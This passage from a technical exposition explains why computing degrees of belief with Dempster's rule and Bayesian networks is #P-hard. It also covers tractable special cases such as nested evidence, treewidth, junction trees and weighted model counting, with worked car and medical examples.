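Orponen (1990), in *Dempster's rule of combination is #P-complete*, gave such a proof for Dempster's rule. Pinto Prieto and de Haan (2022), in *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster’s rule of combination*, have a simpler version in which every source reports a single set. It starts from a formula without negations, whose clauses join variables with "or". Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete, as Valiant showed. Two steps turn the formula into a body of evidence:

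1. Create one state for each clause, plus one extra state, written \*.
2. For each variable, create a report with a certainty of 1/2. The report excludes the clauses that contain the variable, so its set consists of \* and all the other clauses.

The formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃) and (*x*₁ or *x*₃) has three clauses, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in order. The variable *x*₁ occurs in clauses 1 and 3, so its report leaves the set {2, \*}. Similarly, the report for *x*₂ leaves {3, \*} and the report for *x*₃ leaves {1, \*}. Each truth assignment corresponds to the combination of reports in which a report is sound if its variable is true and unsound if its variable is false.

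| True variables | States left by the sound reports | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, \* | False |
| *x*₁ | 2, \* | False |
| *x*₂ | 3, \* | False |
| *x*₃ | 1, \* | False |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | \* | True |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | \* | True |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | \* | True |
| All three | \* | True |

Every combination has weight 1/8, and four of them leave only \*, so Bel({\*}) = 4/8 = 1/2.

The match holds for every formula of this kind. A clause remains among the open states exactly when none of the true variables occurs in it, which means that the clause is false. So \* is the only state left exactly when all the clauses are true. With *n* variables, each combination has weight $2^{-n}$, and no combination is contradictory because every set contains \*. Therefore

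$$\mathrm{Bel}(\{*\})=\frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}$$

Multiplying the degree of belief by $2^n$ gives the count. Writing down the evidence takes very little time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Dempster's rule would give one for every function in #P.

Orponen's original construction also covers formulas with negations, but each of its sources must divide its weight between two sets, as Zadeh's doctors do. The source for a variable *v* gives 1/2 to the set of clauses that do not contain *v* and 1/2 to the set of clauses that do not contain not-*v*, with \* added to both sets. For the formula (*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or *z*), the source for *x* gives 1/2 to {2, \*} and 1/2 to {1, \*}. The source for *y* divides its weight equally between {2, \*} and the set of all states, and the source for *z* does the same between {1, \*} and the set of all states. The belief in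 {\*} is 4/8 because four of the eight truth assignments satisfy the formula.

Limiting each source to one set does make it easier to decide whether a proposition *P* has any support at all. In Orponen's construction, Bel({\*}) is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so the question is NP-hard without this limit. If each source reports only one set, an agent can take each state in *P*, intersect all the reported sets that contain it, and check whether the result lies inside *P*. The degree of belief in *P* is positive if this holds for at least one state, and zero otherwise.

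### Hardness without contradictions

The evidence in these reductions contains no conflict, so the rescaling step that Zadeh criticised does not cause the hardness. Yager's rule and the unnormalised rule differ from Dempster's only in how they treat conflict, so they give the same answers on this evidence and are just as hard to compute.

The disjunctive rule is much easier to compute. A union of sets lies inside *P* only if each of the sets does, so the combined belief in *P* is the product of the beliefs from the separate sources. But this product never rises as sources are added. If ten sources each support a proposition to degree 0.9, the combined belief is only about 0.35, although agreement among ten independent sources ought to make an agent more confident.

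Measuring the conflict in a body of evidence is also #P-hard. Removing \* from the three sets in the example leaves {2}, {3} and {1}. The four combinations whose intersection contained only \* now have an empty intersection, so the conflict κ is 1/2. In general, κ equals the proportion of satisfying assignments. (A variable that occurs in every clause would produce an empty set, but its two cases are easy to count separately.) An agent using κ to detect disagreement among its sources would therefore face the same obstacle as one computing the degree of belief.

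### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian network can also encode the same formula. Three variables without parents stand for *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and each is true with probability 1/2. Each clause has a node that is true when at least one of the clause's variables is true. An output node is true when all the clause nodes are true. The probability that the output node is true equals the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is again 4/8.

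For longer formulas, an output node with *k* parents would need a table of $2^k$ rows, which would take exponential time to write down. A chain of "and" nodes, each with two parents, avoids this. If a variable is negated in a clause, the table for that clause's node can treat "false" as the value that makes the clause true.

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, because the output node has a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Multiplying that probability by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions, so the problem is also #P-hard. This applies even if the agent has received no evidence, since the output node's prior probability is already hard to compute.

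The calculation can also be hard in networks with a very limited vocabulary. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) covers networks in which each node is either an independent coin or the "and" of its parents. If the evidence and the proposition state only that certain nodes are true, the calculation is a simple product, because every coin involved must have come up true. Evidence that a node is false removes this shortcut. The node "*x*₁ and *x*₂" is false exactly when the clause (not-*x*₁ or not-*x*₂) is true. If an agent learns that "*x*₁ and *x*₂", "*x*₂ and *x*₃" and "*x*₁ and *x*₃" are all false, the probability of this evidence is the proportion of assignments with at most one true variable, which is again four out of eight.

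Unlike Bayesian inference, Dempster's rule is hard even when the agent has a complete list of states, because it attaches weight to sets of states, and 50 states have $2^{50}$ subsets. The list in the reduction to Dempster's rule is short, with one entry per clause and one for \*. A Bayesian with a prior over such a list can multiply each state's prior by the probability of each report and then add up the results, which takes about 5,000 multiplications for 50 states and 100 independent reports. Bayesian inference becomes hard when a network describes exponentially many states without listing them.

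### Asking only whether belief exceeds a threshold

A car might brake whenever its degree of belief that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds some threshold, such as 0.9. Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem of deciding whether most candidate solutions pass an efficient check.

A procedure in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) turns the threshold question into a majority question. It draws a random state from the network by choosing a value for each variable after its parents, and then accepts or rejects the state. For a proposition *a*, evidence *e* and a threshold *q* of at least 1/2, the rules are:

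- If the state agrees with both *e* and *a*, accept it with probability 1/(2*q*).
- If it agrees with *e* but not with *a*, reject it.
- If it does not agree with *e*, accept it with probability 1/2.

Adding up the three cases gives

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac{P(a,e)}{q}-P(e)\right),$$

which is more than 1/2 exactly when the posterior $P(a\mid e)$ is more than *q*.

In the earlier network with a camera alarm and a radar alarm, both alarms fire with probability 0.09, and the probability that they both fire and there is a pedestrian is 0.072, so the posterior is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the procedure accepts with probability 0.503, so the answer is yes. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts with probability 0.495, so the answer is no. Both acceptance probabilities are close to one half because the two alarms rarely fire together, even though the posterior is not especially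 close to either threshold. A longer list of unlikely observations would bring the acceptance probability even closer to one half, and running the procedure a few thousand times would not show whether it was above or below.

The procedure shows that threshold questions are no harder than majority questions. To show that they are no easier, we can add a node to the network for a formula that copies the output node with probability 0.2 and is otherwise true. If the output node has probability *r* of being true, the new node has probability 0.8 + 0.2*r*. This exceeds 0.9 exactly when *r* exceeds 1/2, that is, when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula.

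Adding one more report to Orponen's construction gives the same result for Dempster's rule. If the extra report names {\*} with certainty 0.8, Bel({\*}) becomes 0.8 plus 0.2 times the proportion of satisfying assignments. Changing that certainty lets us compare this proportion with different fractions, so binary search recovers the exact count here too. An agent that only needs to know whether its degree of belief passes a threshold therefore gains little in the worst case.

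Formulas with short clauses are an exception when the threshold is a fixed fraction of all assignments. Suppose every clause has two literals and the question is whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Each clause rules out a quarter of the assignments. If three clauses have no variables in common, the proportion that satisfies all three is (3/4)³, or about 0.42, so the answer is no. If the formula does not contain three such clauses, some set of at most four variables includes at least one from every clause. Each of the at most 16 settings of these variables leaves at most one variable in each clause, which makes the satisfying assignments easy to count. More elaborate arguments give polynomial-time algorithms for any fixed clause length, although exact counting is #P-complete even for two literals.

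An agent could not rely on this exception, because the extra report, with a suitable certainty, turns the question "is my belief above 0.9?" into one about a tiny fraction of the assignments, and the argument from separate clauses no longer works. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* proves that deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause has more than *k* solutions is PP-complete when *k* is part of the input.

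### Restrictions on the evidence

In the reduction to Dempster's rule, each report excludes one state for each clause that contains its variable, so hardness results for restricted formulas carry over to restricted evidence. Catherine Greenhill proved in 2000 that counting satisfying assignments remains #P-complete when each variable occurs in at most three clauses. Pinto Prieto concludes that Dempster's rule is #P-hard even if each source reports a single set that excludes at most three states.

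This is discouraging, because sources that exclude only a little are common. A medical test may rule out only three of a hundred diseases. The problem also remains hard when few sources bear on any one state. Valiant's formulas with two variables per clause produce evidence in which exactly two sources exclude each state except \*, and counting the formulas' satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

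But the calculation is easy if each source excludes only one state. No source then affects more than one state, so whether the sound reports exclude one state is independent of whether they exclude another. The probability that they exclude every state outside *P* is a product with one factor per state, and the conflict is a similar product over all states. Difficulty arises when reports overlap, because whether one state is excluded then gives information about whether others are.

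Exact computation is also fast when each source leaves only a few states open. Pinto Prieto proves this for any fixed limit *c* on the number of states in a reported set. The agent adds one report at a time and keeps a running total of the weight on each possible intersection, instead of listing combinations of reports. Intersecting two small sets never produces a larger one, so apart from the set of all states, only sets of at most *c* states can carry weight. With *N* states, there are at most $(N+1)^c$ such sets.

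Suppose there are 50 states and each report narrows them down to one or two. The agent needs 1,277 totals, one for each of the 50 single states, the 1,225 pairs, the empty set and the set of all states. Each new report requires two multiplications per total, so 100 reports take about 255,000 multiplications, compared with $2^{100}$ combinations. Pinto Prieto doubts that this case is common in practice, because every source would have to be highly informative.

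The same running totals help when there are few states. The driverless car has only six states and therefore 64 possible sets, whatever its classifiers report. It could combine a thousand reports with about 128,000 multiplications. The number of combinations doubles with every report, but most of them lead to the same few sets. Dempster's rule becomes hard to compute only when the numbers of states and reports both grow.

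Limiting the number of variables helps less with Bayesian networks, because each variable can have many values. With *n* variables of *d* values each, an agent can add up the probabilities of all $d^n$ states. For a fixed *n* this is polynomial in *d*, but five variables with 100 values each have ten billion states. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* shows that the threshold question, with the number of variables as the parameter, is complete for the class W[1]PP. This makes it unlikely that any algorithm could keep the exponent of *d* from growing with *n*.

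### Rules that are easy to reason with

An agent that stores its knowledge as logical rules could try to make the computation easier by keeping the rules simple. A popular choice is the Horn clause, which has at most one literal without a negation. It can express a rule such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*" or a prohibition such as "not both *a* and *b*". Deciding whether a set of clauses has a solution takes linear time if they are all Horn clauses or if they all have two literals.

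Roth proves that counting is nevertheless intractable for Horn formulas and for formulas without negations, even when clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. Valiant's result already implies that counting is hard for Horn formulas, because replacing every variable by its negation turns (*x*₁ or *x*₂) into (not-*x*₁ or not-*x*₂), which is a Horn clause, without changing the number of solutions. A mechanic's list of pairs of faults that never occur together has this form. A program can quickly check whether the list is consistent, but computing the proportion of consistent cases in which a given fault occurs is as hard as any problem in #P. Roth finds that approximating the count is also intractable for most of these restricted languages.

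Parity conditions are an exception. A condition such as "an odd number of *x*, *y* and *z* are true" is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination finds the number *r* of independent equations, and a consistent system with *n* variables has $2^{n-r}$ solutions. For formulas built from a fixed set of constraint types on true-or-false variables, counting solutions takes polynomial time if every type is equivalent to a set of parity conditions, and is #P-complete otherwise. Evidence about diseases or objects on a road rarely takes the form of parity conditions, so a designer is unlikely to gain much from restricting only the types of constraint.

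### The multi-layer model

For one choice of evidential demands and allocation function, the multi-layer belief model coincides with Dempster's rule, so Pinto Prieto and colleagues conclude that computing degrees of belief with the model is #P-hard.

The computation is no easier for the driver-assist car, despite its higher demands. In the reduction, every reported set contains \*, so any set built from them by unions and intersections contains it too. Therefore no two arguments conflict, and the driver-assist car accepts the same arguments as the autonomous car. The smallest dense set is also just the intersection, so the hardness proof covers both cars, with either intersections or smallest dense sets.

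The autonomous car with unions is an easy special case. For any proposition *P* other than the set of all states, the car can compute its degree of belief in *P* without summing over combinations. It is the probability that no report outside *P* is sound minus the probability that no report at all is sound. For "moving object" this gives 0.25 × 0.55 − 0.01375, or about 0.12.

It is harder to show that the full model requires nothing more powerful than counting. Pinto Prieto and colleagues assume that polynomial-time procedures exist for allocating a combination of reports to a set and for checking whether the agent accepts that set as a justification. They then build the degree of belief from the certainties by multiplication, addition and division. Because #P contains only functions with whole-number values, they represent each fraction as a numerator and a denominator.

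The proof relies on closure properties of #P. *What is in #P and what is not?* (2022) defines a closure property as an operation that produces a function in #P whenever its inputs are functions in #P. Addition and multiplication are closure properties. For a sum *f* + *g*, a certificate is a certificate for either *f* or *g*, with a label to show which. For a product, it is a pair of certificates, one for each function.

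Pinto Prieto and colleagues also state that #P is closed under division. Pinto Prieto's thesis cites Ogiwara and Hemachandra (1993) for the closure properties used in the proof. But Ogiwara and Hemachandra proved that #P is closed under integer division, which rounds the result down, only if UP and PP are equal, and these two classes look very different. UP contains the yes-or-no problems with a checker that accepts exactly one certificate when the answer is yes and none when it is no.

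To see why, suppose a checker accepts *f* of $2^m$ possible certificates, and never all of them. Dividing *f* by $2^{m-1}$ and rounding down gives 1 if at least half pass and 0 otherwise. If the result were always a function in #P, there would be another checker that accepts exactly one certificate when at least half pass and none otherwise. Every majority question would then have a unique short proof of a "yes" answer, which theorists consider very unlikely.

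The theorem about the multi-layer model survives, because the proof does not need integer division. Dividing one fraction by another takes only multiplications of numerators and denominators. The long sums need more care, since adding exponentially many fractions with different denominators could produce numbers too large to write down. This problem disappears if all the weights have a common denominator from the start. Write each certainty as $p_j=a_j/d_j$ with whole numbers $a_j$ and $d_j$, and give each combination **E** the whole-number weight

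$$w(\mathbf{E})=\prod_{E_j\in\mathbf{E}}a_j\prod_{E_j\notin\mathbf{E}}(d_j-a_j)$$

The common denominator cancels, so the degree of belief is the model's earlier ratio with *w*(**E**) in place of δ(**E**). Both sums are now in #P. A certificate is a combination **E** and a number from 1 to *w*(**E**), and the checker tests whether the agent accepts *f*(**E**) and, for the numerator, whether *f*(**E**) implies *P*.

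Strictly speaking, a degree of belief is a quotient of two #P functions, not a #P function itself. Calling its computation "#P-complete" means that two calls to a #P oracle are enough to find it, and that an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every function in #P.

### What a designer has to give up

Unless every #P function has a polynomial-time algorithm, no method for computing degrees of belief, whether by Dempster's rule or in Bayesian networks, can be exact, fast and fully general. A method can be both exact and fast if the agent accepts only certain kinds of evidence, such as evidence from sources that leave only a few states open. An approximate method may be fast on a wide range of evidence. An exact method that accepts arbitrary evidence will take far too long on some inputs.

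That last option is reasonable when the agent never has much evidence. Thirty reports have about 1.07 billion combinations, and a computer that checks a billion per second could check them all in about a second. That delay would be fine for a diagnostic program but too long for a car.

Evidence that makes the computation hard may also be rare. The reductions use reports that are all exactly 50% certain and whose sets overlap in whatever pattern the formula requires. Reports from real sources may have a much simpler structure. Vehicle classifiers often report nested categories, such as "vehicle" and "motorbike", and medical findings tend to point to families of related diseases. A designer has to examine the evidence in a particular application to find out whether it makes the computation easy.

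The reductions also depend on extreme precision. With 100 reports, one more satisfying assignment changes the degree of belief by $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. An agent that rounds its beliefs to two decimal places would miss this change, so proving that the exact value is hard to compute does not show that a rough value is hard to compute.

Some related quantities are easy to compute exactly. When each source reports one set, a single state is compatible with a combination of reports as long as no sound report excludes it. Its plausibility before rescaling is therefore the product of one minus the certainty of each report that excludes it. In the car example, only the motorbike report excludes a moving pedestrian, so the pedestrian's plausibility before rescaling is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. For a moving motorbike, it is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Rescaling would divide both by the same amount, so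 the car can rank the states by plausibility without computing the conflict. But the ranking only shows that a motorbike is more plausible than a pedestrian, and a cautious car might need to brake for the pedestrian anyway.

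## Computing the exact value when the evidence has structure

An agent can compute an exact degree of belief without going through every combination if its reports overlap in a simple enough pattern. Nesting is the easiest such pattern to check for.

### Nested evidence

A collection of sets is a hierarchy if any two of its sets are either disjoint or nested, as with the categories "vehicle", "motorbike" and "pedestrian".

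If every report names a different set in a hierarchy, sound reports are consistent only when their sets lie one inside another, and together they leave open the smallest of these sets. The weight of a reported set *A* before rescaling is therefore a single product,

$$p_A\prod_{B\not\supseteq A}(1-p_B)$$

where $p_A$ is the certainty of the report that names *A*, and *B* runs over the reported sets that do not contain *A*. A hundred reports give at most 101 weights, one for each reported set and one for the set of all states.

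Evidence against a set makes this harder. Twenty tests, each giving evidence against a different disease, can leave over a million different sets open. Glenn Shafer and Roger Logan published a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in 1987. Unless they contradict each other, reports about *A* and the sets inside it can affect the rest of the calculation in only three ways: they can confine the actual state to *A*, rule out all of *A*, or leave states open both inside and outside *A*. The algorithm therefore works up from the smallest sets, carrying forward only the weights of these three outcomes.

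In Gordon and Shortliffe's small example of a patient with jaundice, one observation supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and a third supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6.

| Set *A* | Confined to *A* | *A* ruled out | Both sides open | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.36 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

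The first row combines the two observations about hepatitis. Ruling out hepatitis does not rule out cirrhosis, so the weights 0.14 and 0.06 both count as "open" for the larger set. The third observation then moves 60% of their sum, 0.20, into the "confined" column. The consistent weight is 0.44, and the belief in "hepatitis or cirrhosis" is 0.36 / 0.44, or about 0.82.

The belief in any proposition *P* is 1 minus the share of the consistent weight that leaves some state outside *P* open. For hepatitis that is 1 − 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.55. An agent can find this share by deleting the states in *P* from every set and repeating the calculation. Deleting states never makes nested or disjoint sets overlap partially, so the method works for every proposition. Pinto Prieto states the result only for propositions in the hierarchy and their negations.

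### Testing for a hierarchy

A report against a set is a report for its complement, so a designer looking for a hierarchy may use either the set or its complement for each report. Pinto Prieto and de Haan turn the search into a logical formula whose variables record these choices. For any two candidate sets that overlap without one containing the other, a clause with two literals rules out using both. The formula has a solution exactly when a hierarchy exists, and an algorithm can find a solution in linear time.

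The proof also gives a test, which needs no formula, for whether replacing some sets by their complements can produce a hierarchy. Two sets *B* and *C* divide the states into four regions: in both, only in *B*, only in *C*, and in neither. If all four regions contain states for any pair, no choice of complements produces a hierarchy. If every pair leaves at least one region empty, the designer can produce a hierarchy by taking the smaller of each set and its complement. For 100 reports, the test requires checking 4,950 pairs.

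Pinto Prieto describes a patient with a high fever whose findings fail the test.

| Finding | Possible causes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory symptoms and positive tests | Bacterium, virus | 0.9 |
| Inflammation markers | Bacterium, virus, autoimmune disease, parasite | 0.95 |
| Spoiled food | Intoxication | 0.2 |
| Exposure to animals | Parasite | 0.1 |
| Neurological tests | Virus, autoimmune disease | 0.85 |

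The last finding in the thesis has a misprint, since its two masses are 0.85 and 0.1, which add up to 0.95 instead of 1. The calculation here uses 0.85 and 0.15. The respiratory and neurological findings share "virus", each has a cause that the other lacks, and neither includes a parasite or intoxication, so all four regions contain states.

One option is to drop evidence until the rest forms a hierarchy. Finding the smallest number of reports to drop is equivalent to the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest nodes of a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. The problem is NP-complete, but the fastest algorithm that Pinto Prieto cites takes about $1.2738^r$ steps, plus a small polynomial term, to find *r* reports to drop. Finding 40 reports to drop takes about 16,000 steps, plus that term. In the fever case, dropping one report is enough, but the result is useless because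 only the respiratory and neurological findings together single out a virus. Dropping either one lowers the belief in a virus from about 0.76 to zero.

Pinto Prieto and de Haan's other approach keeps all the evidence. It merges sets that overlap partially until only nested and disjoint sets remain, and works out each merged group by brute force. For the patient with a fever, it goes as follows:

1. Merge the respiratory and neurological sets into "bacterium, virus or autoimmune disease".
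2. Combine the two reports. This puts 0.765 on "virus", 0.135 on "bacterium or virus" and 0.085 on "virus or autoimmune disease", and leaves 0.015 uncommitted.
3. Replace the two reports with a single report of the merged set, with certainty 0.985.
4. Apply the method for hierarchies. The belief in the merged set is about 0.98.
5. Multiply by the share of the merged set's weight that is on "virus", 0.765 / 0.985. The belief in a virus is about 0.76.

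The last step works because none of the other reports distinguishes between the three causes in the merged set. If the correct values for the misprint are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the belief in a virus is about 0.81.

The running time is $2^r$ times a polynomial, where *r* is now the number of states in the largest merged set. Here *r* is 3. But one merge can lead to more, because a merged set is larger and so more likely to overlap with others. The sets {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, {*d*, *e*} and {*e*} all merge into one set of five states. Treating {*d*, *e*} as evidence against {*a*, *b*, *c*} keeps the largest merged set to three states. Pinto Prieto leaves open how to find the best choice of this kind efficiently.

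If there are few possible states, an agent can compute the exact value even when the sets are not nested. For each set *A*, the total weight of the combinations that leave all of *A* open is the product of the uncertainties, $1-p_j$, of the reports whose sets do not contain *A*. A standard procedure called the fast Möbius transform then converts these totals into masses in about $n2^n$ steps for *n* states, or 21 million for 20 states. Chaveroche, Davoine and Cherfaoui (2021), in *Focal points and their implications for Möbius transforms and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, say that such computations become difficult at about a dozen states. They show how to get exactly the same result from a smaller collection of sets that depends on the evidence, which makes it practical to handle more states if the reports produce few different intersections.

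### Variable elimination and treewidth

In a Bayesian network, the relevant structure is the links between variables. Suppose the lens of the car's camera is dry at first. In each second, a dry lens becomes wet with probability 0.1 and a wet lens stays wet with probability 0.9. To find the probability that it is wet in the 30th second, one could list every possible history and add up the probabilities of those that end with a wet lens. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are $2^{30}$ histories, over a billion.

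Going forward one second at a time is much quicker. The probability of a wet lens is 0 in the first second, 0.1 in the second and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in the third. By the 30th it is about 0.499. This takes only about 30 products of small tables, because the condition of the lens in one second depends only on the second before, so the agent can forget everything earlier.

The general method is called variable elimination. To eliminate a variable, the agent multiplies together all the tables that mention it and adds up the entries over the variable's values. The result is a new table over the other variables in those tables. This gives the same answer as the full sum because of the distributive law, *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*).

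The order in which the agent eliminates variables affects how large the tables get. Suppose "pedestrian" has arrows to 20 alarms. Eliminating "pedestrian" first creates a table over all 20 alarms, with more than a million entries. If the agent eliminates the alarms first, no table has more than two variables.

Treewidth measures how good the best elimination order is. It is defined using a graph that links any two variables that occur in the same table. Each time the agent eliminates a variable, its remaining neighbours all become linked to one another, since they now share a table. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. A chain has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and a square grid with *k* variables on each side has treewidth *k*.

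For a network of *n* yes-or-no variables with treewidth *w*, eliminating variables in the best order takes roughly $n2^{w+1}$ steps. A network of 100 variables with treewidth 5 takes about 6,400 steps, but a treewidth of 40 requires a table with about 2.2 trillion entries.

Treewidth matters for Dempster's rule too. Computing beliefs is #P-hard even if exactly two reports exclude each state except \*. But if the reports form a line and only two neighbouring reports exclude each state except \*, the agent can process them in order, keeping one running total for combinations in which the latest report is sound and another for those in which it is unsound. With 30 reports, each 50% certain, 2,178,309 of the $2^{30}$ combinations exclude every state except \*, so the belief in {\*} is about 0.002.

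### Junction trees

An agent usually wants posteriors for many variables, and a junction tree lets it compute them without repeating the elimination for each one. The tree's nodes are clusters of variables, arranged so that the clusters containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. To pass a message from one cluster to the next, the agent combines the first cluster's table with the messages from that cluster's other neighbours, then sums out the variables that the next cluster lacks. One message in each direction along every link is enough to find the posteriors of all the variables.

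In *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, Shenoy and Shafer (2013) prove that this works for anything with suitable operations for combining information and reducing it to fewer variables. The crucial condition is that, before combining two items, the agent can remove a variable that occurs in only one of them. For probabilities, the operations are multiplication and summation. For belief functions, they are Dempster's rule and a projection that drops the unwanted variables from every joint state in a set.

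The method takes more computation for belief functions because they attach weight to sets of joint states. A cluster of three yes-or-no variables has eight joint states and 255 non-empty sets of them. A cluster of five has 32 joint states and over four billion such sets. Exact propagation therefore needs either very small clusters or evidence that gives weight to few sets.

Shenoy and Shafer find that the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest clusters, and that making these as small as possible can be very difficult. Software generally chooses the order in which to eliminate variables by a rule of thumb, such as taking the variable with the fewest neighbours next. A poor order increases the time and memory needed but does not change the answer.

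Having few links does not guarantee a low treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that as links are added to random networks, bounded treewidth disappears while the networks are still sparse. A designer who learns a network from data can limit its treewidth. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), earlier experiments suggest that such a limit does not greatly restrict how well a network can represent real data, and that it may improve predictions on new data. Finding the best network within a limit above 1 is NP-hard. The answers are exact for the restricted model, but they may be wrong if the world has dependencies that the model leaves out.

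### Weighted model counting

A calculation can be easy even when its treewidth is high. Suppose each of 1,000 reports would, if sound, exclude a certain state. The clause "at least one of these reports is sound" links all 1,000 variables to one another, so the treewidth is 999. Yet the probability of the clause is just 1 minus the product of the reports' probabilities of being unsound. Treewidth depends only on which variables occur together, not on how simple the relation between them is. Weighted model counting uses the relation itself, written as a logical formula.

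For Dempster's rule with one set per report, take a variable for each report that is true when the report is sound. For each state outside the proposition *P*, write a clause that lists the reports that exclude it. All the clauses are true exactly when the sound reports exclude everything outside *P*. Let *W*(*P*) be the total weight of the assignments that satisfy them, where a true variable contributes its report's certainty and a false one contributes the remainder. This total includes the contradictory combinations, whose weight κ is the same count with a clause for every state. Therefore

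$$\mathrm{Bel}(P)=\frac{W(P)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

In the driverless car example, the sound reports rule out everything except pedestrians exactly when the pedestrian report is sound, so *W*(*P*) is 0.45. The conflict is 0.3375, so the formula gives a belief of about 0.17, as before.

Pinto Prieto uses a longer formula with a variable for each report, each state and each report-state pair, which makes 5,150 variables for 100 reports and 50 states. The state variables let an agent choose the proposition later. Adding one state variable to each clause of the shorter formula has the same effect with only 150 variables. To ask about *P*, the agent sets the variables for the states in *P* to true, which makes their clauses true.

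### Compiling once and counting often

Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, so rewriting the problem does not remove the difficulty. But the formula depends only on which sets the reports name. If the sets stay the same while the certainties change, the agent can do most of the work in advance by compiling the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates over variables and their negations. The circuit needs two properties:

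- It is decomposable if the inputs of each "and" have no variables in common. Their weights can then be multiplied.
- It is deterministic if no two inputs of an "or" can be true together. Their weights can then be added without counting anything twice.

The earlier formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃) and (*x*₁ or *x*₃), which is true when at least two of its variables are true, has this circuit:

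(*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or (not-*x*₂ and *x*₃))) or (not-*x*₁ and *x*₂ and *x*₃).

Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives the weighted count. If all three reports are 50% certain, it is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25) + 0.125 = 0.5. If the certainties change to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the same circuit gives

$$0.9\times(0.6+0.4\times0.3)+0.1\times0.6\times0.3=0.666$$

No recompilation is necessary, and the calculation takes one step per gate input.

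Pinto Prieto requires only decomposability, which is not enough. The formula "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₂ and *x*₃) or (*x*₁ and *x*₃)" is equivalent and decomposable, but adding the weights of its three terms gives 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.99, which counts three times the case in which all three variables are true. Every disjunctive formula without contradictory terms is decomposable, and counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete. Pinto Prieto's method works if the agent uses a compiler that produces circuits with both properties, and such compilers are widely available.

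The method suits an agent with a fixed set of sensors whose reliability varies. Setting a report's certainty to zero removes it from the calculation, so the agent can also leave out each report in turn to find the one that contributes most to the conflict. Compilation may take exponential time and produce an exponentially large circuit, but Pinto Prieto proves that it takes polynomial time when the reports name sets in a hierarchy. The proof uses ordered binary decision diagrams, which are circuits that test the variables in a fixed order and have both properties.

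Pinto Prieto suggests air traffic control as a possible application. The main limitation is that the designer must list in advance every set that a report might name, and must recompile from scratch if a report names an unforeseen set.

A few surprises are manageable without recompiling, though. Suppose a new report names the set *E* with certainty *p*. If it is unsound, nothing changes. If it is sound, it excludes every state outside *E*, so the other reports only have to exclude the states in *E* that are outside *P*. The new total is

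$$(1-p)\,W(P)+p\,W(P\cup(S\setminus E))$$

and the existing circuit can compute both terms. In the example, the belief in {\*} is 0.666. If a new report names {1, \*} with certainty 0.5, the other reports only need to exclude state 1 when it is sound, which they do with probability 0.96. The belief rises to 0.5 × 0.666 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.813. Each further surprise doubles the number of evaluations, so ten take 1,024. An agent could handle a handful in this way and recompile when it has time.

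### How exact model counters work

An agent that needs only one answer can give the formula to a model counter, a program that counts solutions directly. Many exact counters, including sharpSAT, use a search with component caching:

1. Choose a variable, count the solutions with the variable true and with it false, and add the two counts.
2. After each choice, remove the clauses that are already true. If a clause has only one literal left, make that literal true.
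3. If the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, count each group separately and multiply the counts.
4. Store the count for each group, and look it up if the same group occurs again.

Suppose a formula has seven variables and the clauses "*x*₁ or *x*₂", "*x*₂ or *x*₃" and so on up to "*x*₆ or *x*₇". If *x*₄ is true, the remaining clauses separate into two groups of three variables, each with five solutions, which gives 25 in total. If *x*₄ is false, *x*₃ and *x*₅ must be true, and each side has three solutions, which gives nine more. So 34 of the 128 assignments satisfy the formula.

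The cache helps when different choices lead to the same group. If the counter starts with *x*₁ instead, making *x*₁ and *x*₂ both true leaves the clauses from "*x*₃ or *x*₄" onwards. Making *x*₁ false forces *x*₂ to be true and leaves the same clauses, so the counter looks up the second count. Without a cache, the counter would repeat this work at every stage along the line.

The same search can produce a compiled circuit. Each choice of a variable becomes a deterministic "or", and each separation into groups becomes a decomposable "and". Whether to count or compile depends mainly on how often the agent will query the same sets.

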